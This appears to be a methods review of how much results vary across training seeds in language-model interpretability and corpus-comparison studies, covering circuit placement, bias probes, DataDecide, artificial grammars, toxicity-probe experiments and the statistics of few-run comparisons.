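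Experiments on very small models suggest why a circuit's position varies across seeds. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained transformers with three layers and one head per layer. An induction circuit can use any two heads in different layers, so three circuits are possible, and the initial weights influence which one the model learns. Large initial weights within a circuit don't guarantee that the model learns it, and one of the three also seemed to need a large starting value outside the circuit. A model with 6 layers has 15 pairs of layers and one with 12 has 66, so deeper models have more places to put the same circuit.

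*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar difference in models trained on nested brackets. One additional seed reached comparable accuracy with its specialised attention in layer 0, whereas the main circuit had it in layer 1. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), an older study of a small model, found that its main results about the parts of the induction circuit held across five sets of initial weights, and that changing the data order made little or no difference. Data order does affect the loss of language models, but the 2024 study's comparison was qualitative and its task was much simpler.

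Many recent papers report that their circuits are stable "across seeds", but the seed usually controls only the search for a circuit within one trained model. Many probing studies also vary the seed only within one trained model.

| Study | What the researchers repeated | Overlap between the circuits found |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | The search, with three seeds and different examples | 0.86–1.0 of connections |
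| *CircuitSteer* | The draw of examples, twice, on Gemma-2-2B | 0.58–0.77 of connections |
| *Certified Circuits* | The search, 40 times, on image classification | 0.97 on average |

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuit that tracks whether a noun refers to something living, and *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to steer a model's behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a search method designed for stability, partly because earlier work found that a common method can return quite different circuits from the same data. The overlap measures differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

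Repeated searches may find different circuits that implement the same mechanism. In *CircuitSteer*, the steering directions computed from two circuits had cosines of 0.90 to 0.97, although many of the circuits' connections differed. Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying sequences, using tokens that varied in how common they were in the pretraining data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections. But in models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between common and rare tokens also left the computation intact.

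This finding matters for corpus comparisons. If a medical term is common in corpus A and rare in corpus B, the same test sentence could lead the search to different connections in the two models, even if both copy sequences in the same way. Researchers should therefore count shared connections and also test whether each circuit's components can perform the other circuit's function.

### Using heads to compare corpora

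The layer where a head appears is weak evidence about the training data. In the nine 14M Pythia runs, the strongest head for ambiguous words was about equally likely to be in layer 3 or layer 4. Even if the corpus had no effect, a model trained on corpus A and one trained on corpus B would therefore disagree about the layer roughly half the time. Five runs per corpus would help only if the split were extreme. If the head were in layer 3 in four of the five A runs and one of the five B runs, an exact test would give p = 0.21. If it were in layer 3 in all five A runs and none of the B runs, p would be 0.008.

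Timing looks more promising because it varies so little between seeds. If a corpus caused previous-token heads to form at step 4,000 instead of step 1,000, the delay would stand out clearly. But Pythia runs of the same size also share their batch size and learning-rate schedule, so a researcher would have to hold these fixed and save checkpoints often enough to see the difference.

A researcher could compare whole sets of heads by using one minus the average best-match score as the distance between two runs and permuting the run labels, as for other distances between models. The heads in run 1 may have closer matches in run 2 than the heads in run 2 have in run 1, so the distance should average both directions. All the runs should use the same prompts, optimiser, depth and number of heads, and each layer needs its own noise floor.

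Bali and colleagues never trained the same architecture on both of their corpora, so their results can't show how much the corpus matters. But their 50 public runs of each small configuration could serve as one side of a comparison between corpora. Someone would then only need to train the same configurations, which have at most about 25 million non-embedding parameters, on a second corpus.

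## Experiments that vary the corpus and repeat each run

To isolate a data effect, researchers have to train several models on each of at least two corpora and keep everything else the same. Few groups have done this for language models, and most of them measured the models' behavior rather than their internal representations.

### What to hold fixed

Two corpora are rarely the same size. Suppose corpus A has 10 billion tokens and corpus B has 5 billion. If each model makes one pass over its corpus, the A models train for twice as long. If every model trains on 10 billion tokens, the B models see every document twice. Using a random sample of 5 billion tokens from A avoids both problems but leaves out half of A.

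Both models also need the same tokenizer. A tokenizer fitted to legal text might keep "plaintiff" whole where one fitted to web forums splits it into three pieces, so a probe applied to one token's activations would be tested on a whole word in one model and a fragment in the other. The comparison is still not entirely fair if the shared tokenizer was fitted to corpus A alone, because it will split corpus B's words into more pieces, and the same number of tokens will cover less of B's text. Fitting the tokenizer to an equal mixture of the two corpora is safer.

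The training recipe includes the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the rule for restarting failed runs. If a researcher tunes the learning rate on corpus A and reuses it for corpus B, some of the gap between the resulting models may come from the tuning. Tuning on a third corpus, or equally on both, removes A's advantage.

### Swapped pronouns in 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues used the MultiBERTs to test whether a change to the training text reduces gender bias. The change adds sentences in which male and female pronouns are swapped at random, to weaken the link between pronouns and words such as "doctor" or "nurse". They measured bias in three steps:

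1. Freeze a BERT model and feed its vectors for pieces of text to a small two-layer network. Train that network on OntoNotes, an annotated collection of texts, to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing.
2. Test it on Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences about 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. Give each occupation a score for how differently the network treats male and female pronouns.
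3. Correlate the 60 scores with official statistics on the share of men and women in each occupation.

A correlation near zero means the network's errors don't follow the gender balance of real jobs. Sellam and colleagues trained five of these small networks on every BERT model to average out some of the noise from the small networks' own seeds.

The experiment compared three groups of 25 models. The first was the original MultiBERTs. The second was those same models after another 50,000 steps of training on the text with swapped pronouns. The third was new models trained on that text from scratch for two million steps.

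| Comparison | Average bias correlation | Difference | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, then the same models after further training (paired) | 0.423, then 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |
| Further training, then training from scratch (unpaired) | 0.256, then 0.192 | −0.064 | 0.132 |

The average for further training differs slightly between the rows, probably because both figures are averages over bootstrap samples.

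The original models' correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, and from about 0.0 to 0.4 after further training. Their accuracy on Winogender varied much less, at 62.6 percent with a deviation of 1.2 points, and barely changed after further training. Measuring only accuracy would have missed both the effect of the text and the variation between seeds.

Most of the variation came from pretraining and not from the small network. When Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each original model, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they ignored the pretraining seed and drew random sets of five scores, it was only 0.05. They also trained 25 small networks on each of five BERT models. The average bias correlation was 0.368 for seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1, a gap of 0.203 between two models trained on the same text. That is larger than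 the average effect of the swapped pronouns. If further training had lowered seed 1 by the average amount, it would have ended at about 0.41, still above the untreated seed 0. Someone who had only those two models would have concluded that swapping pronouns increases bias. (Seed 1 was the most unusual of the five, so most pairs would be less misleading.)

Pairing avoids this mistake because it compares each model with itself. The second comparison has no pairs because the models trained from scratch share no checkpoint with the others. In this comparison, which illustrated the Multi-Bootstrap earlier, resampling only the occupations gave a p-value of 0.053. That figure leaves out seed variation, so it is roughly what Sellam and colleagues would have obtained if they had trained an unlimited number of models and found the same gap. More runs would therefore do little to settle the question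 unless they also used more than 60 occupations.

### Two confounds, and what the classifier reads

The treated models in the paired comparison differ from the originals in both their training text and their 50,000 extra training steps. The right control would train every original model for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text, but Sellam and colleagues don't describe one. The extra steps add only 2.5 percent to the training, so they seem unlikely to explain a fall of 0.162. However, resuming training often means raising the learning rate again after it has decayed, which could disturb a model whatever text is used.

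The intermediate checkpoints from five of the runs allow a partial check on the effect of the extra steps, because late in training they are 100,000 steps apart. A researcher could measure how much the bias correlation changes between 1.9 and 2.0 million steps on unchanged text. If it usually changes by 0.02, the extra steps are a minor worry, though this wouldn't test the effect of restarting the learning rate.

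The second confound is that the models trained from scratch had 20 hidden words to predict per sequence, while the original MultiBERTs had up to 80. If the sequences were equally long, the new models had about a quarter as many predictions to learn from. The difference of 0.064 could therefore reflect the masking as well as the longer exposure to swapped pronouns.

The same problem affects the comparison between the 25 original models and the 25 trained from scratch, which would otherwise come closest to the standard design. Both groups were trained for two million steps, and their averages are 0.423 and 0.192. The gap of 0.231 is large relative to the seed variation, but the corpus isn't the only difference between the groups.

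Because the BERT model is frozen, the small network can only use what is in BERT's representations. A consistent change in the network's bias after further training therefore means the representations changed in a way that matters for this task. It doesn't show that the models now contain less information about gender and occupation. The network learned its task from OntoNotes, which may contain stereotypes of its own, and the association could still be present in a form the network relies on less. To check, a researcher could train a new probe for each model to predict an occupation's gender balance from its vector alone. If the probes did equally well before and after the treatment, the information would still be there and only the network's use of it would have changed.

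### DataDecide

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of models trained on different corpora. It includes 1,050 models, which cover 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and 25 corpora, with three seeds for each combination of size and corpus. All models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, with hyperparameters that depend on model size but not on the corpus.

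The runs for all three seeds finish at 1 billion parameters, but at the other sizes the second and third stop after 25 percent of the target compute budget. The paper also describes an analysis of "fully trained" 150M models with three seeds, which seems to conflict with this, so estimating a noise floor at a smaller size would first require checking which checkpoints exist.

Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict which of two corpora will give a large model the higher benchmark score. For every pair of corpora, they checked the prediction against the average of the three large runs, at 1 billion parameters. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models gave the right answer for about 80 percent of pairs.

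Seed noise limits how well any such ranking can work. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most tasks. Two corpora with that much variation and three runs each would have to differ by about 4.5 points to pass the t-test described earlier. Many of the 25 corpora are variants of one another, so they are unlikely to all differ by that much.

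How often noise reverses a ranking depends on the noise compared with the spread of the corpora. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and τ the standard deviation of the corpora's true averages. If both are normally distributed, a comparison of one run on each of two randomly chosen corpora picks the better one with probability

P = ½ + (1/π) arctan(τ/σ).

| Seed noise as a share of the spread between corpora | Pairs ranked correctly |
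|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 65% |

Even if small and large models ranked the corpora identically, seed noise about three quarters as large as the spread among corpora would lower the share of correct predictions to 80 percent. The 20 percent of wrong predictions in DataDecide could therefore come from noise, from corpora that help small models more than large ones, or from both. Magnusson and colleagues also found it hard to separate the two causes.

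They did find that both the variation between seeds and the differences between corpora matter. Some benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gave good predictions because the seeds differed little, while others, such as ARC-Easy, did so because the corpora differed a lot. BoolQ, on which Kim and colleagues found a seed deviation of 3 points, was nearly useless for choosing between corpora until the models were close to full size. Changing the metric helped in several cases. On two coding tests, accuracy ranked the corpora hardly better than chance, but the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer predicted about 80 percent of the large-model rankings.

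The same ratio could help researchers choose a representational measure. DataDecide's results all concern benchmark performance, but its models are public, so a researcher could apply probes or similarity measures to the 75 finished models with 1 billion parameters. For each measure, they would divide the spread between corpora by the spread between seeds, then prefer the measures with the highest ratios. This would also help them avoid the insensitive measures described earlier.

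Three seeds give a poor estimate of the seed variation on one corpus, but running three seeds on each of 25 corpora gives a good estimate of the average variation. If the variation is similar across corpora, pooling the estimates lowers the gap needed to distinguish two corpora, from 2.27 to 1.64 seed standard deviations. A researcher who tests all 300 pairs of corpora would still have to correct for multiple comparisons.

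Some of the corpora are also closely related, which would help to show which property of the text matters. Four are versions of one corpus, Dolma 1.7, without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit posts, or without Flan, a collection of instruction data. Three others are mixtures of Dolma and DCLM, with 25, 50 or 75 percent DCLM. If a probe's accuracy rose steadily with the share of DCLM, seed noise would be an unlikely explanation, because it doesn't depend on the proportions. However, when a source is removed and the token count stays fixed, other text takes its place, so a model trained without Reddit posts is also trained on more of everything else in Dolma.

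Smith, Reddy and Schwab describe a similar design at a larger size in a conference abstract, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants that differ only in initial weights, data order or data subset. The variants' output distributions differed but became more alike during training. The abstract gives no figures for these differences, so it doesn't show whether changing the subset had a larger effect than changing the seed.

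### Ninety-six grammars with the same meanings

Natural corpora differ in vocabulary, topic and style all at once. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, avoided this by generating 96 artificial languages that express the same meanings. They simplified sentences from a 100-million-word English collection, converted them into a formal representation of their meaning, and used 96 different grammars to turn that representation back into sentences. The grammars combine five properties:

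- the order of subject, verb and object (three options)
- whether a possessor comes before or after its noun
- whether the case ending goes on the object or on the subject of a transitive verb
- whether verbs in clauses such as "(I think) Mary sleeps" keep their ordinary ending
- how the language marks the participants in an action nominal, a noun phrase that describes an event, such as "the teacher's correction of the essay" (four options).

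The researchers trained three GPT-2-small models on each language, with different initial weights and data orders, for a total of 288 runs. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to grammatical sentences than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. The tests covered 34 grammatical phenomena, and average accuracy was 88.4 percent.

| Word order | Case ending on the object | Case ending on the transitive subject |
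|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| Subject–object–verb | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Verb–object–subject | 86.2% | 89.0% |

These results are averages over seeds, reported without the spread between them. Three runs per language would usually be too few to make up for that, but each figure in the table averages 16 languages with three runs each, and the two languages being compared always match on the remaining properties. Even if results varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, seed noise in the gap between two such averages would be only about 0.6 points, and the smallest gap in the table is 2.4. Varying several properties in every combination also uses compute efficiently, because each run contributes to several comparisons.

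Claims about a single language are much weaker. With the same seed deviation, two individual languages would have to differ by 6.8 points to pass a t-test on three runs each. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld plot an average for each of the 96 languages, and small differences between neighbouring languages in that plot could easily be noise.

The study also shows that it may not be possible to hold every aspect of training fixed. Every model trained for 70,000 steps, but the same content takes up more tokens in some languages than in others. The models therefore made between 2.59 and 2.96 passes through their corpora, a difference of up to 14 percent. Equalising the number of passes would have given the longer corpora more training steps. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld could check whether the difference matters by testing whether accuracy rises with the number of passes among otherwise similar languages.

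Like DataDecide, the study measures behaviour. Its 96 corpora have matching meanings, so its models would be well suited to testing whether a grammatical property also changes how a model represents a sentence.

### Corpora that change the spread

The comparisons so far have been between averages, with the variation between seeds treated as noise. The corpus can also determine how large that variation is.

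*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studies this with small Transformers that learn to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will eat", moving the main clause's auxiliary verb gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can bark eat?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will eat?" The training questions fit both rules, so the only clue to the right one comes from other sentences, which the model has to copy unchanged. Some of these have a clause in the middle, as in the dog example, and others have it at the end.

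Qin and colleagues trained models with the same 50 random seeds on each mixture of copied sentences. Every run reached 100 percent accuracy on questions like those in training, but the mixture strongly affected performance on questions that separate the two rules. None of the 50 runs learned the correct rule when no copied sentence had a clause in the middle, while most favoured it when every copied sentence had one.

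With mixed data, runs that differed only in seed could end with opposite rules. Others never settled and kept switching during training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |accuracy(t) − accuracy(t − 1)|,

the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, where |T| is the number of checkpoints. Stable runs ended with either 0 or 100 percent accuracy on every mixture, and mixtures of the two kinds of sentence produced more unstable runs.

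The variety of the text had a similar effect. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct sentence structures among the copied sentences. With fewer than five, the runs were stable but memorised particular structures instead of learning a general rule. Between about 5 and 20, they were unstable and often differed from one another. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the correct rule. A noise floor measured on a very varied corpus would be far too low for a moderately varied one.

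In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the question task with 80 seeds per mixture and twice as many training steps. When 10 percent of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, the average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80 percent. But individual runs fell into two groups, one near zero and the other between 80 and 100 percent. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when all the copied sentences favoured the correct one.

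They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 80 seeds per mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
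| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% (guessing) or above |
| Above 20% | All runs at about 25% or above |

A score near zero means that the model doesn't answer in the required format. At a 10 percent share, the seed largely determines whether a run learns the format. The seed matters much less at 5 percent, where most runs fail, and above 20 percent, where all runs succeed.

These runs share most of their starting weights, because Zhao and colleagues replaced only the top of one pretrained model. Seeds might have a larger or different effect in full pretraining. The models in the question task were trained from scratch, so they don't have this limitation, but the task's language is tiny and artificial.

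The two groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy, so scoring answers as right or wrong does not fully explain them. The training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak. As in Yang and Park's experiment, the runs' similar training losses did not predict how differently they would perform.

If a run succeeds with probability p, scores h when it succeeds and l when it fails, the variance across seeds is

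p(1 − p)(h − l)²,

plus whatever variation there is within each group. With scores of 100 and 0 percent, the standard deviation is 50 points when half the runs succeed, 30 when nine in ten do and 10 when 99 in 100 do. A corpus that raises the success rate from 50 to 99 percent therefore raises the average and also makes the seed variation five times smaller.

These experiments measure models' answers, not their representations, but some evidence links the two. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined the Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. It reports that abilities appear suddenly, at random points in training, when a model learns the attention patterns a task depends on. Measurements of attention heads could therefore also have two peaks, with the relevant pattern present in some runs and missing in others. The study used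 one corpus, so it doesn't show whether different text would change how often the pattern forms.

### Two corpora that differ only in how often a run succeeds

Suppose a probe scores 90 percent on a run that has learned some distinction and 60 percent on a run that hasn't. Eighty percent of runs on corpus A learn it, compared with 40 percent on corpus B. The average scores are then 84 and 72 percent, a difference of 12 points. But no single run scores 84 or 72, and runs that learn the distinction score 90 percent on either corpus.

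With one run per corpus, a researcher would see one of three results.

| Result | Probability | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the A run succeeds | 48% | 30 points in favour of A |
| Both succeed or both fail | 44% | None |
| Only the B run succeeds | 8% | 30 points in favour of B |

None of these is close to the true 12 points. The first would suggest that models learn the distinction from corpus A and can't learn it from corpus B, although 40 percent of the B runs do.

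In a typical experiment, five runs per corpus would give four successes on A and two on B. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.52. The researcher needs about 28 runs per corpus, more than the MultiBERTs suite contains, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Three runs are often too few even to show that outcomes fall into two groups. On corpus A, all three would have the same outcome 52 percent of the time, and the measured seed variation would then be close to zero.

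Reporting the median doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the long-run medians are 90 and 60 percent, so they exaggerate the gap. If the success rates were 95 and 60 percent, both medians would be 90 percent and would show no gap. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), an older study of image models, reports medians over five fine-tuning seeds that varied only the order of the training examples. An appendix shows that, for its two best models, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the rest, which a median of five can't reveal.

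Zhao and colleagues instead report the share of runs that succeed and the average score of those runs. In the example, this would correctly show that 80 percent of runs succeed on one corpus and 40 percent on the other, and that successful runs average 90 percent on both. The researcher should choose the cutoff for success before comparing the corpora, and plot every run, because some runs may fall between the two groups, as the unstable runs did in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

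## Corpus comparisons that rest on one or two runs

Researchers who compare the internal representations of models trained on different text often train only one or two models per corpus. How much such a study can show depends on what the researchers use in place of repeated runs.

### Toxic text and toxicity probes

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding toxic text to the pretraining data helps a model represent toxicity, and whether its toxic output then becomes easier to suppress. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from the forum 4chan, which they treat as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained on each of the six mixtures with two seeds, for a total of 12 runs.

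The researchers examined the representations using 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset in which people have judged whether each text is toxic. For every attention head, they recorded the output at each text's last token and fitted a linear probe to predict the human judgement, using four fifths of the texts for training and the rest for validation. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads gets 384 probes. The average probe was more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the model trained with none (p = 0.0002). The 95 percent interval for the difference is 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate.

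Neither the main text nor the appendix names the test or its unit. Li and colleagues describe a comparison between two models and plot the accuracies of all their heads, so the unit was probably the head. The numbers also fit a test on heads better than a test on runs. With an interval that narrow, a t-test on the four runs would have given p = 0.004, and an ordinary test on the heads would have given about one in a trillion. Neither matches the reported p-value, but a resampling test on the heads could, because with 5,000 shuffles it can't give a p-value below 0.0002.

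If the unit of analysis was the head, this is pseudoreplication, and the p-value accounts for variation between heads but not between runs. The gap is about seven times the standard error that the interval implies. With one run per mixture, a correlation of only 0.03 between heads in the same run would reduce that ratio to about two. Any chance difference in training that made one run slightly better at representing toxicity across its heads would produce such a correlation.

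The conclusion depends on how much a run's average head accuracy varies between seeds. The middle of the interval is a gap of 0.93 points. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.2 points, two runs per mixture would be plenty. At 0.5 points, chance would produce a gap this large about 6 percent of the time, and at 1 point about 35 percent. Li and colleagues don't report this standard deviation, though their 12 runs would give a usable estimate.

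### More toxic text also meant more text

The amount of C4 stayed fixed, so adding 4chan text raised the total from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion, a 28 percent increase. The extra training could have improved the probes regardless of what the added text contained. Li and colleagues compared MMLU accuracy across checkpoints with equal token counts, and it ranged only from 31.2 to 32.8 percent. That suggests general ability didn't change much, but they don't report the toxicity probes for those checkpoints. Fitting those probes would require no new pretraining.

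Equal token counts would bring back a different problem, since the models with more 4chan text would then be trained on less C4. 4chan posts also differ from C4 in being short and informal, and a model trained on many of them may represent any informal text better. Adding the same amount of polite forum text instead would test this. Another check, which takes less compute, is to probe the existing models for something unrelated to toxicity, such as the topic of a news story. If those probes also improved by about 0.9 points, toxicity would be an unlikely explanation.

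### The toy experiment and the steering results

The probe comparison is only one part of the study, and other parts have better support. Li and colleagues first trained tiny Transformers on artificial sequences with 12 features, which the models had to represent using only four numbers per token. They repeated this ten times with different seeds for each data mixture. They define the entanglement of feature i as

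E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other features j,

where v(i) is a vector of length one in the feature's direction. High entanglement means that changing one feature inevitably changes another. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average can't fall below √(8/44), or 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as they became more common.

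This gave a prediction for the larger models before anyone examined them, which makes the probe result more credible. But the probes measured accuracy, and the prediction was about entanglement. A head can separate toxic from harmless text very accurately along a direction that also encodes something else.

The steering experiments test the representation more directly. In activation steering, the researcher shifts the outputs of selected heads along a probe's direction while the model generates text. Li and colleagues steered the 30 best heads and rated the resulting text for toxicity from 0 to 100. On prompts from ToxiGen, the model trained with 10 percent 4chan text scored 49.5 without steering, and the clean model, trained with none, scored 41.4. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3 and the clean model's to 36.3. Steering also worsens a model's general predictions, so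 the fairest comparison is between settings that worsen them by similar amounts. With medium steering, the clean model still scored 28.3 and had a higher loss than the weakly steered 4chan model (2.72, compared with 2.65). On a second set of prompts, the same two settings gave nearly equal toxicity, so the 4chan model's only advantage there was its lower loss.

The results also form a series, in which toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 percent, then increased. Two other methods of reducing toxicity produced similar curves. With DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, the scores on ToxiGen prompts were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 for shares from 0 to 20 percent.

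The shape of this curve is less convincing than it looks, because five results in random order would have a single low point, with no other dips, 13 percent of the time. The agreement between methods isn't independent confirmation either, because they all start from the same pretrained models. If the runs with 10 percent happened to be easy to detoxify, every method would benefit. The size of the change is better evidence, since seed variation would have to be very large to produce a 12-point fall.

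### Three more comparisons

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They trained one model for each of four mixtures at two sizes, plus one larger model on the other four languages alone. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but its features reconstruct the outputs of the feed-forward layers, both in their own layer and in later ones. For each feature f, they computed

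H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l),

where p(l) is language l's share of the sequences that activate the feature. H is high for features active in all languages and zero for features active in only one.

In all five of the larger models, the middle layers had the highest scores. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that models develop a shared multilingual space whether or not English dominates the training text. One run per mixture supports this kind of claim fairly well, because a pattern that appears in all five models has in effect been repeated five times. But five out of five is still compatible with a pattern that appears in only 55 percent of runs.

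Harrasse and colleagues' claims about differences between mixtures are much weaker. As the share of English rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77 to 84 percent. The model's seed and the transcoder's seed could both affect these figures, and we can't tell by how much with only one run per mixture. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully studied sensitivity to seeds.

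*Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni, 2025) uses seven specialised corpora, such as film reviews, tweets and medical abstracts.

One study pretrained BERT models on collections of specialised text, either from scratch or starting from a BERT model already trained on books and Wikipedia. It then fitted probes for nine tasks, using between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples. Starting from the general model helped most when the specialised text shared many words and phrases with the task. The rank correlation between this overlap and the probes' improvement was 0.74 across all tasks.

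The averages come from five seeds, but the main text doesn't specify whether those seeds repeated the pretraining or only the probing. The correlation covers 63 combinations of seven corpora and nine tasks, but one lucky pretraining run could raise the scores on all nine tasks, so the effective sample size is closer to seven. Every improvement is also measured against the same general model, so if that model happened to be poor at recognising toxicity, all seven corpora would seem to help with it.

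By contrast, Chan, Huang and colleagues trained three models per mixture and plotted the standard deviation in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). Their models had 163 million parameters and learned to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. They kept the total amount of text at 1.1 billion tokens while varying the share of example comparisons from 0 to 1 percent, which avoids the confound in the toxicity study. However, they analysed the models' answers and not their activations.

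| Study | Runs per corpus | Unit of analysis | Reported seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 | Probably the attention head | None for the probes |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 1 at each size | Transcoder feature | None |
| Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni | Unclear | Combination of corpus and task | None in the main text |
| Chan and colleagues | 3 | Run | Standard deviation, for answers only |

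### What can stand in for more runs

Researchers most often use few runs because training takes so much compute. Each of the toxicity models took up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 192 chip-hours, so ten runs for each of the six mixtures would have taken up to about 11,500 chip-hours. Limited compute doesn't make a result from few runs more certain, but researchers can make a narrower claim, for example about the particular models they trained.

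A very large effect can make up for having few runs if there is independent reason to think seed variation is much smaller. The reduction in toxicity with weak steering may qualify, but the 0.93-point difference between probes doesn't. Even a large gap can mislead when each run either learns something or fails to.

A dose-response trend, in which the effect grows with the amount of one kind of text, can replace some repeated runs because every mixture adds information about the noise. Suppose Li and colleagues computed the average probe accuracy for each of their 12 runs, and let s be the estimated standard deviation across seeds. The table shows how large the difference in accuracy between the 0 and 25 percent mixtures would have to be for significance at the 5 percent level.

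| Use of the runs | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Compare two runs at each end and ignore the other eight | 4.30 s |
| Compare the same four runs, but estimate s from all six mixtures | 2.45 s |
| Fit a straight line to all 12 runs | 1.88 s |
| Train six runs at each end instead | 1.29 s |

Fitting a straight line more than halves the difference needed to detect an effect and requires no new training, but it assumes that the effect is linear and that seed variation is the same for every mixture. Putting all 12 runs at the two end mixtures would be even more sensitive, but it would miss a low point at 10 percent. The published probe comparison covers only the two ends, so the probe results can't yet show a dose-response trend.

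A trend also can't rule out a confound that grows with the dose. In the toxicity study, models given more 4chan text also got more training, so extra training alone could produce a steady rise in probe accuracy. The series from Chan and colleagues is more convincing because their token budget was fixed. Models trained with 0 or 0.01 percent example comparisons never learned to compare countries correctly. Those trained with 0.1 percent began to do so after about 2,500 steps, and those with 1 percent began within the first 1,000 steps.

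Predicting a result in advance gives a researcher fewer chances to find something by luck. But a prediction doesn't measure how much runs vary, so it can't replace an estimate of the noise floor. The 10 percent optimum in the toxicity study came from the results, not from a prediction, so confirming it requires new runs.

Agreement across model sizes is closer to real repetition, because each size requires a new run. If the corpus had no effect, four sizes would all show a difference in the predicted direction only 6 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues found that their small models went through up to three phases, favouring first the country mentioned more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one. The phases came in the same order in the OLMo-2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, although some tasks and sizes lacked some phases.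 Repeated small runs and single large ones therefore support the same general account. But the OLMo-2 models all learned from natural text, so their runs don't repeat the experiment on the mixtures.

Results can also differ between model sizes. Harrasse and colleagues found similar multilingual scores in every layer of their smaller models, without the peak in the middle layers. They suggest that four layers are too few for the pattern to form. That is plausible, but the smaller models were also trained on different text (translated children's stories).

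Other researchers' results can also help if their comparison is similar enough. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained without text related to biological threats resisted later attempts to restore that knowledge. But models trained on text with harmful content filtered out were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. Together, these results fit the finding that removing toxic text has drawbacks, but suggest that it may not extend to other kinds of filtering.

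Finally, some questions about data don't require a second corpus. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, related how often terms appear in the pretraining data to how well a linear map captures facts about them, such as the capital of France. Frequency varies between terms within a single run, so the terms can serve as the units of analysis for a claim about that model. A regression fitted to these measurements also predicted term frequencies with low error for a different model trained on a different corpus. This is a good test of whether the relationship generalises, but the frequencies weren't assigned at random, so common terms may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them easier to represent.

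### Borrowing a noise floor from other models

A researcher who can train only one or two large models per corpus could estimate seed variation from smaller models or from a public suite. This assumes that the variation is the same in those models as in the large ones, or that it changes with size in a known way. The training recipe must also match, since the choice of optimiser alone can change how stable attention heads are.

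Even a perfectly matched suite of ten runs gives an uncertain estimate of seed variation. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. Because of this uncertainty, the gap between two single runs has to exceed 3.2 measured standard deviations, instead of the 2.8 that would be enough if the true value were known.

PolyPythias shows that seed variation measured in small models can greatly underestimate the variation in larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues recorded when each run moved from one state of its weights to the next. At 160 million parameters, the first transition came at step 2,000 in every run, which would suggest no seed variation in its timing at larger sizes. At 410 million, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even excluding the two failed runs.

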